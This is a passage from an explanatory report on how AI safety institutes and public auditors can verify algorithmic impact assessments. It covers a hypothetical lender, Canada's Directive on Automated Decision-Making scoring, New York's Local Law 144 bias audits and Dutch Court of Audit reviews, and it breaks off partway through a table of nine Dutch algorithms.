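# How a national AI safety institute can verify developers' algorithmic impact assessments

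## What an impact assessment claims and what it means to check it

An algorithmic impact assessment is a document in which an organisation states what harm an AI system could do, to whom, and what the organisation has done about it. The organisation may be the firm that built the system (the developer) or the firm or agency that uses it (the deployer). Governments now ask for these assessments for public services, lending and, more recently, the most capable AI models. Someone then has to check whether they are true. An obvious candidate is the national AI safety institute, a state technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises government, though most institutes currently test models and do not check assessments.

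### A lender's assessment

A hypothetical consumer lender wants to use a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. The model estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history, and the lender rejects anyone whose estimate exceeds 8%. Before switching over, the lender tests the model on 40,000 of its old loans, 36,000 of which the borrowers repaid, and runs it for three months in a few branches. A director then signs the assessment, whose front page states that it covers everything the rules require. The rest of the assessment can be reduced to five statements.

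| Heading | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The model decides applications for personal loans of up to €10,000 and nothing else. |
| Affected groups | About 200,000 people apply each year. Those with under three years of credit history, many of them young or new to the country, run the greatest risk of a wrong rejection. |
| Error rates | Of applicants who would repay, the model turns away 10% (3,600 of 36,000 in the test). For those with a short history the figure is 12% (720 of 6,000). |
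| Safeguards | A loan officer re-examines every rejected applicant with a short history before the letter goes out. |
| Remaining risk | Low. |

The error rate for borrowers with longer histories is 2,880 out of 30,000, or 9.6%. So the lender admits to a gap of 2.4 percentage points and relies on the loan officer to close it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *AI assurance?* (2023), found no standard process or common vocabulary for impact assessments, but it did find five recurring components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning what to do about them, arranging to monitor them and reporting the result. The lender's assessment includes all of these except monitoring.

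European lenders will have to write something similar. EU law treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private firms that score people for credit or insurance, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra's *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An amending law has delayed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amending law also loosens the terms for these assessments, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

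### Where the idea came from

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement on actions they propose. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, a US research group. They had public agencies in mind, such as police forces that buy crime-prediction tools, courts that use risk scores, and school districts that rate teachers by formula. In their view, impact statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, though agencies had become more attentive to it. An assessor could also miss the main harm. In Corpus Christi, Texas, highway planners failed to foresee that their road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents obtained a multi-million-dollar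 settlement.

Under the 2018 proposal, an agency would assess its own system, open it to outside researchers, announce it to the public before acquiring it, invite comments, and give affected people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. Three of these five elements let outsiders contradict the agency. Reisman and colleagues considered this important because without oversight the assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* records that Canada soon made a checklist-style version compulsory for its own agencies.

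### Data protection assessments, audits and risk reports

Several related documents have similar names. A data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for risky uses of personal data, covers how an organisation handles people's information. In it, the lender would explain why it needs applicants' bank records, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The lender could handle every record properly and still reject creditworthy applicants. Reisman and colleagues also noted that organisations do not have to publish data protection impact assessments and that outside researchers have no built-in role in them.

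The Ada Lovelace Institute defines an audit as external scrutiny of a system or the process around it, usually once the system is in use. An audit can show whether the system behaves as its developers intend or claim. In the lender's case, an auditor tests the claims the lender makes in its assessment.

A risk report is the equivalent of an impact assessment for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). In it, the developer argues that the risk of severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, is acceptably low. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to submit a transparency report describing how they assessed catastrophic risk. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that a developer can comply with that law while making claims nobody can verify. Evidence is also harder to get than it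 is for the lender, which has 40,000 old loans to count. A frontier developer is mostly arguing about catastrophes that have not happened, so it must infer from the model's behaviour in tests what people, or the model itself, might do later.

### National AI safety institutes

The British government founded its institute in November 2023, the same month that 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies, including France and Japan. Several institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to have "safety" in its name.

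Staff at AI safety institutes test models for dangerous capabilities and try to get round the models' safeguards, but the institutes mostly lack authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Eleven have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

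The assessments, meanwhile, go to other authorities or to nobody. In the same survey, under a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because the assessor is sometimes itself an authority with no one else to report to. But only 22% of all the survey's provisions are in binding law, so even a written duty to share often has no legal force.

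The World Internet Conference reaches a somewhat more favorable conclusion in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Using public information on 24 countries, it judges that more than 40% have relatively stable arrangements for independent verification and compliance review. But it rated whether arrangements exist, while Schwab and colleagues also asked whether anyone has the power to enforce them. Even by the more lenient measure, most of the 24 countries lack relatively stable arrangements.

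### The author holds the evidence

Even if an institute received the lender's document, the lender would still hold the loan files, the test results, the model and the officers' notes. The lender has also spent money on the model and wants to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at frontier developers, where company staff have access but also a conflict of interest, and outsiders without that conflict often lack access.

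This can distort an assessment even if nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. At the lender, an analyst who runs the test four ways and reports the best-looking result may sincerely believe she picked the most sensible method. In-house auditors only partly solve the problem, because Reisman and colleagues worried that they could be captured by their clients' incentives.

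Self-assessment is still useful because the lender knows its model better than any official will. Reisman and colleagues also wanted agencies to do assessments themselves, partly so that they would understand what they were buying. But the process often stops there. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, in some cases only as an alternative.

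### Five levels of checking

Verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. A checker can settle some of the lender's claims by reading the assessment, but others require access to the lender's files, its model or its later decisions. Checking therefore has five levels, each of which requires more access than the one before: completeness, reasoning, evidence, re-testing, and comparison with what happens in use.

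#### Completeness

The checker needs only the document and the list of what the rules require, which she compares to find gaps. In the lender's case, the document lacks the plan for monitoring the model after launch that the rules in this example require, so the director's statement on the front page is false. Once the lender adds a paragraph on monitoring, the document passes, even if that paragraph contains little detail.

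Vague rules weaken even this check. Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a kind of test but not the benchmark or the failure condition, so a developer can fill in every field of the form without stating what result would have counted as bad.

#### Reasoning

Here the checker asks whether the lender's conclusions follow from its own figures. She needs the technical annex, with the method and assumptions behind each number, and the right to question the people who wrote it. She also needs to know some statistics.

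The error rates are the weakest part of the assessment. The lender writes about "applicants who would repay", but it tested the model on old loans, which excludes everyone its staff turned away. The 10% therefore describes past borrowers, and the lender has no basis for extending it to all 200,000 applicants. A completeness check would have missed this because the lender had filled in the error rates.

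She can also check whether the safeguard is feasible. The annex forecasts that 16,000 people with short histories will be rejected each year and lists one officer with 1,600 working hours, which leaves six minutes per file. The lender replies that it meant four officers. That would allow 24 minutes per file, which makes the claim at least possible.

#### Evidence

To find out whether the officers do the work, the checker has to read the lender's records: the officers' logs, the raw test output, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the model. She will also want to interview staff. In the three-month trial, the model rejected 1,000 people with short histories, and the logs show that officers opened 310 of those files before the letters went out. So the statement that an officer re-examines every such rejection is false, and the checker could not have discovered this from the assessment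 alone.

The same records would show that the analyst ran four tests and reported one. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four "assurance levels". At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months with decision records, samples of logs and staff from several departments, and they can detect this kind of cherry-picking, or practice that departs from policy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the idea further, with evaluators who work inside the developer. They could cross-check the evidence and see whether staff carry out the required practices, whereas an outsider would depend on the documents the developer shares.

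#### Re-testing

Even honestly kept records can contain a wrong number. To catch one, the checker needs the model and a set of loan files from which she, not the lender, draws the sample. Suppose she selects 2,000 repaid loans to people with short credit histories and runs the model on them. It rejects 420, or 21%, whereas the lender reported 12%.

This happened because the analyst had removed every file with a blank field, such as a missing employer, before the original test. People with short histories leave more blanks, so this removed more of their files. She logged the step as routine data cleaning. A checker who read the log would have found that the test was real and accurately reported.

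Re-testing may require less access than firms fear. Reisman and colleagues thought that outside researchers could examine many systems without the source code, using inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm. But they expected that agencies would often have to hand over training data or a record of past decisions.

#### Comparison with what happens in use

A year after launch, the checker returns to examine the lender's actual decisions, repayment figures and complaints file. She finds that another department has begun using the score to cut existing customers' credit limits, so the assessment's "and nothing else" is no longer true. Running the model again would not have revealed this, because the model has not changed.

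Some harms show up only at this level because they lie in the pattern of decisions. Reisman and colleagues give the example of New York's stop-and-frisk policing, where an explanation of any single stop would not have revealed that over 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino. They concluded that researchers would almost certainly need ongoing access. The need is greater for frontier systems, where Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

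Even so, the lender's records can't show which rejections were wrong, because people whom the model rejects never get a loan to repay. The checker could ask a credit bureau how those people handled loans from other lenders. Or she could have the lender approve a small random group of applicants whom the model would refuse, and see who repays. The random trial gives the better answer, but some of the group will default and the lender will bear the loss.

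#### Gaps in the ladder

Checkers do not always work through these levels in order. An auditor at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels can query a frontier model for some weeks but sees little of the developer's internal records, so the auditor does limited re-testing without most of the evidence level. An institute that tests whatever models companies choose to submit may be in much the same position. It can learn that a model writes working attack code without learning whether the developer followed its own release rules.

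Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect. Auditors at the second assurance level still assume that the company is not deceiving them, and they can miss undisclosed training runs or sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect such deception only at the two highest levels, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026.

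## Canada's scored questionnaire for government decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in March 2019, has required federal departments since April 2020 to assess any new system that makes or supports decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that turns a department's answers into a score, which determines how much outside review the system gets and whether a person has to make the final decision. Wrong answers may therefore leave a system with weaker safeguards than the rules intend.

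### Which systems need an assessment

The directive binds government departments but not private firms. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions covered at about 97. These institutions must assess a system if it contributes to an "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a permit or refusing a benefit.

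The definition is broad enough to include hand-written rules that replace or assist an official's judgment, even if they involve no AI. It also covers tools that only summarise an applicant's file for the officer who decides, and small pilots with real applicants.

The directive also has significant exclusions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its own statute. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Research projects and national security systems are also exempt, although under the guide, departments should still apply as much of the directive to security systems as they safely can. A department that cannot meet a particular requirement can ask a government review board for an exception.

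The government has amended the directive several times, most recently on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, that amendment made senior officials more accountable and strengthened the rules on testing and monitoring, and the questionnaire gained more detailed questions.

### From answers to a level

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, sets administrative rules for departments, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring in force in May 2026.

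The questionnaire begins with 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of those points, and questions about the impact on people account for 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The points scored on these questions are added up to give the raw impact score.

The next 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting people inside and outside government and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels.

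| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

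The requirements in the last three columns come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the 2025 amendment. The adopted text numbers some clauses differently and may differ in other details.

Under the draft, departments must give people notice of the system at every level, whereas the 2023 directive required none at level I. From level II upwards, departments must also explain why to anyone they refuse a benefit or service. They must publish the final assessment at every level. They fill in the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

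### How one answer can remove the human decision

Suppose a department builds a model to approve or refuse disability benefit claims, and the department's answers to the risk questions total 88 points.

| Risk area | Department's score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 26 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Total | 88 | 169 |

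That is 52%, so the model is at level III and a human must make the final decision on every claim.

The department has 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79.2%, which is just too few for the deduction. An official then changes one answer, worth one point, to say that the system will keep an audit trail. The department now has 62 points, or 80.5%. The tool deducts 13.2 points from the raw score, leaving 74.8, and the percentage falls from 52% to about 44%.

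The model is now at level II, although the model and the harm it could do to a claimant have not changed. It may refuse claims on its own, as long as staff carry out quality checks and can override it. An assistant deputy minister can approve it, whereas level III would have required approval from the head of the department.

Any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 points can make the same drop. A system with 129 to 149 points can fall from level IV to level III, which removes the requirements for a second expert and for the Treasury Board's approval.

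Rewarding mitigation is defensible, since a department that has tested its data and set up appeals has reduced the risk. But the deduction measures this reduction only crudely. A department that consults nobody loses all ten consultation points but can still pass the 80% mark with the other 67. The tool also gives a point for protecting privacy the same weight as a point for preventing wrongful refusals, even when wrongful refusals are the main danger.

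The department could also reach level II without any mitigation. The Secretariat's instructions tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. If the officials don't know enough about a vendor's data to answer two risk questions worth two points each, the raw score falls from 88 to 84, or 49.7%, which puts the system in level II.

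Officials can see these effects as they work. An earlier version of the online questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displayed the score, let departments use it as often as they liked and stored the answers only on the user's computer. Repeated use makes sense while a design is changing, but an official could also try different answers until the level fell, and the Secretariat would see only the version the department published.

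### Who checks the answers

The first check is internal approval by the senior official responsible for the programme, who usually also wants the system to launch. Older assessments did not always identify this official. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the immigration department's assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications and approving some applicants' eligibility, lists the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A". The current questionnaire asks for the name of the responsible assistant deputy minister.

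Outside experts review systems at level II and above before launch, but the department commissions the review, according to the Government of Canada's guide for reviewers. The department can choose a professor, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, an expert from another public body or a contractor that it pays. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it.

The 2025 amendment probably improved expert review. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department could avoid consulting experts by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The draft amendment removes that option and tells reviewers to examine the system, the assessment and its supporting documents. A diligent reviewer could therefore check the reasoning and some of the evidence, which are the second and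 third of the five levels of checking. The draft does not require the reviewer to re-test anything, and a review before launch cannot compare the assessment with what happens in use.

Level I systems get no outside review, though some of them matter to the people affected. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool reports a raw score of 30 and places the tool at level I under an older version of the questionnaire. The tool identifies claims that a recalculation is not expected to change, so that officers can spend their time on others. Officers still do the recalculation if a client asks about their file, but a client whose claim the tool has wrongly sorted may have no reason to ask. The rules did not require an outside expert to check how often the tool makes this mistake.

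The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance and also helps departments interpret and answer the questions. It can ask for documents, since the instructions tell departments to have evidence ready "upon request", but the instructions do not make such requests routine. Under the draft amendment, departments would also have to send the Secretariat, before launch, a summary of how the system meets the directive. Ministers on the Treasury Board approve only level IV systems.

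When a government department buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to test the system and to let outside parties audit it, for example in an investigation or a court case. Many checkers lack this power. The department's contracts should therefore already permit re-testing if somebody orders it.

Enforcement is less clear. The 2023 directive allowed the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance with any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act permits. The draft drops that section, though the Act itself would remain in force. Under the draft, the Chief Information Officer monitors departments and recommends improvements. Responsibility for oversight may also move, since Kervin (2026) reported in *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof* that the government would combine federal technology functions in a new body, Digital Transformation Canada.

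### Few published assessments, many registered systems

Publication is meant to make up for some of these gaps by letting outsiders read an assessment and object to it. Departments were slow to start publishing. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department.

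For years, nobody outside government could tell how many assessments there should have been. In November 2025 the government published its first AI register, which listed over 400 systems from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries.

Dividing the 22 assessments by the 409 systems gives about 5%, which isn't the compliance rate, partly because the two counts are 15 months apart. Das and colleagues found that 44% of the systems were still in development, so many had not reached the point at which a department must publish an assessment. About 160 systems, or 39%, were in production. Many of the systems, such as the legal research tools that government lawyers use, also make no decisions about anyone.

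The directive covers staff tools that help an officer decide, so departments can't excuse the shortfall by pointing out that 86% of the registered systems are for government staff. Das and colleagues also cite a separate register from Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. That figure has the same weakness, because they don't report how many of the 303 needed one. Both comparisons suggest a large gap, but its size is unknown.

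The federal register could show which required assessments have been published if it recorded which systems fall under the directive and linked to their assessments. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa proposed such links. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she lists the information in each entry, including the system's purpose, vendor, status and data sources, and notes that only some of the required assessments are on the government's portal.

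### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues also looked for what the register omits. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify the system's data. Few describe how staff learn to use the system or what they should do when it is wrong. Many entries for tools that classify or summarise documents mention no limitations, although some errors are inevitable in these tasks.

One example is a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically triggers a search.

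Some systems may be missing. The immigration department uses software called Chinook to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues found no entry under that name. They note that the department may have listed it under another name, but people who know it only as Chinook still couldn't find it.

They conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they studied the entries and not the systems. A department whose entry doesn't mention training may still train its staff well, and if the form has no field for training, the omission is a fault of the form. The government had also called the register an early version. It compiled the entries from existing material, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions,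 and acknowledged that some were incomplete (Government of Canada, 2025).

A second version may fix some of this. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* set a deadline of the end of 2026 for it, and officials reported in June that drafting was on schedule. The planned register would cover how each model was trained, how the department looks for bias and what quality checks it has in place. Those details would give an outside checker specific claims to test.

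### The government's case

The government defends publication mainly as a way to build trust. When the register launched, Treasury Board President Shafqat Ali called it an important step in "building public trust" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The Secretariat also expects the register to help departments avoid building the same tool twice. It argues that self-assessment through the questionnaire helps departments understand and manage their own risks, ideally while they can still change the design.

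The second argument is fairly strong. Officials who have to answer 106 questions about data, appeals and affected groups will probably notice problems they would otherwise have missed. This benefit doesn't depend on anybody checking the answers, but the reliability of the score does, because the department gets lighter duties if it reports less risk or more mitigation.

Publication also lets anyone read the immigration department's answers and the points beside them, and Das and colleagues could not have done their study without the register. But a reader can check only whether an assessment is complete and its reasoning is consistent. In the disability benefit example, she would see that the department claimed to keep an audit trail, but she could not inspect it. If the department had published nothing, she might not know that the system existed.

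### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has no formal part in this process. The Secretariat's instructions do not mention it, and the draft directive gives it no role. New legislation could change this. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) promises new AI laws over the next five years as part of a national strategy.

The draft accepts experts from any federal institution for level II and III systems, so the institute, as a federal body, could already review one if a department invited it. For level IV systems, which can do the most harm, the draft names four federal bodies whose experts qualify (the National Research Council, Statistics Canada, the Communications Security Establishment and Shared Services Canada), and the institute is not one of them.

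## What public auditors found in New York City and the Netherlands

Someone reading one of Canada's published questionnaires cannot see the system it describes. Public auditors in New York City and the Netherlands had more access, because they could question officials and ask them for records. In New York, private employers must have their hiring software tested, and the auditors examined the city department that enforces this rule. The Dutch auditors examined government algorithms directly.

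### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

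The employer has to commission the audit, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome. Most employers that use these tools rent them from software vendors, and the law places no duties on the vendors. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

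The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this covers employers who rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule human judgment.

The same software can therefore be covered at one firm and exempt at another. Suppose two retailers use the same scoring tool in hiring. One gives the score 45% of the weight in its decision and the interview 40%, so it needs an audit. The other reverses the two weights and doesn't need one. An applicant has no way of knowing whether the retailer she applies to needs an audit.

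### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Here are the results for an imaginary employer.

| Group | Applicants | Passed on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
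|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 152 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 300 | 108 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.70 |

An auditor who looked only at sex would find a ratio of 0.90 for women (34.7% against 38.5% for men), and one who looked only at race would find 0.84 for Black applicants. The ratio of 0.70 for Black women appears only when the auditor combines sex and race.

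US regulators and courts often use 0.8 as a threshold, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests possible discrimination and can lead to an investigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity. The imaginary employer could publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

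The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since a ratio based on a handful of people can be misleading. If 20 Native Americans had also applied to this employer, the auditor could have omitted them. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, and most of those were for indigenous groups.

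### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a job seeker could find out. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students recorded anything that might be an audit report or a notice to candidates, and the researchers then removed false positives. They also had emails sent asking the employers for corrections, which turned up two more audit reports.

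| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leans towards firms that hire graduates for professional jobs, so the figures could differ for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

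The students found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but the study can't show how many of these employers broke the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, may give its score too little weight for the law to apply, or may have posted a report on a page that the students missed. Others may be violating the law because they have never heard of it, are still looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call these cases "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

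Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but the researchers had no legal power to check. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, which suggests that the law had at least some effect.

In the audits that employers published, surprisingly few impact ratios (nine of 386) were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of that rule. Several audit providers also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

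The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A low ratio on a public website could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, but this incentive and the interviews make it likely that withholding explains at least some of the pattern.

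### The Comptroller's audit of the city

An enforcement department might get the answers the students could not. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits state and local government, examined how the city's department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the office published its findings in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective".

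Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed officials and read the department's policies and complaint data. The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and trying to report a problem with a hiring tool. Operators misrouted 75% of these calls, which never reached the department, and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

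This mattered because the department relied mainly on complaints to decide whom to investigate. It received very few and had not tried to find out why. Two likely reasons are the misrouted calls and that candidates rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain about it.

The department had also reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the independence of the people who did them, and how the companies had posted them.

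Both reviews covered audits that the companies had put online, so better access does not seem to explain the difference. The Comptroller blamed the department's method. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics. The 17 are still only potential violations, because nobody has established that the companies broke the law.

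All 32 companies came from lists of firms that had already published a bias audit, so neither review covers the employers that most worried Wright and colleagues, those that had posted nothing. The Comptroller's auditors looked for such employers by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for firms that might be using or selling hiring tools. The department did not routinely follow up on such leads.

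### The city's reply

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and check whether companies renew their audits each year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, so that it would not rely only on the documents that companies post.

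But the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. It said it might look at some of the potential violations the auditors had found, but it declined to investigate them all. These refusals weaken its claim about the lack of evidence, because a department that mostly waits for complaints, and rarely receives them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if non-compliance were common.

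Sources disagree about whether the law lets the department do more. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The auditors' view probably deserves more weight because it is more recent and followed a review of the law and the department's procedures. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells help with bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

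WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence), but describes this power in connection with the city's consumer protection law, not Local Law 144. The department's bigger budget will make it harder to cite limited resources as a reason for waiting for complaints.

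The city's own use of AI raises a similar problem. In a separate review, the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, August 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That number may have risen only because agencies are using more tools, and it doesn't show how many they left out.

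### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch auditors began to examine algorithms when the public had good reason to distrust algorithms used by the government. In 2019, it became public that the tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm to pick out parents who might be cheating on childcare benefits. The authority penalised families on mere suspicion based on the system's risk indicators and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). Many had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities. In February 2020, a Dutch court also ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, another government fraud-detection system, violated citizens' right to privacy.

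### The Court of Audit's test framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit is the state's independent auditor, not a court in the usual sense. The Government Accounts Act 2016 gives it the right to examine the records of ministries and other central government bodies. It chooses its own subjects and can start an investigation without a complaint.

It published its first study of algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), in January 2021. For that study, ministries supplied all the information it asked for and gave interviews. The court found that the government had no common set of minimum requirements for an algorithm, so it wrote one in consultation with government organisations. Its framework covers five areas:

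- **Governance:** whether the organisation has set a purpose for the algorithm and decided who is responsible for it.
- **Model and data:** whether the algorithm works as intended and whether its data or results are biased.
- **Privacy:** whether the organisation handles personal data lawfully.
- **IT controls:** whether it knows and limits who can get into the system or change it.
- **Ethics:** whether it has considered matters such as fair treatment.

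The framework applies to simple rule-based systems as well as to machine learning. It also gave the auditors a standard that an algorithm can fail. New York's law has no such standard, so an employer complies once it has published its ratios, however bad they are.

### Nine algorithms

For its next audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms at nine organisations. It looked for a mix of simple and complex systems that were in use, mattered to citizens or businesses and carried a high risk of misuse. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, published in May 2022, found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

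| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
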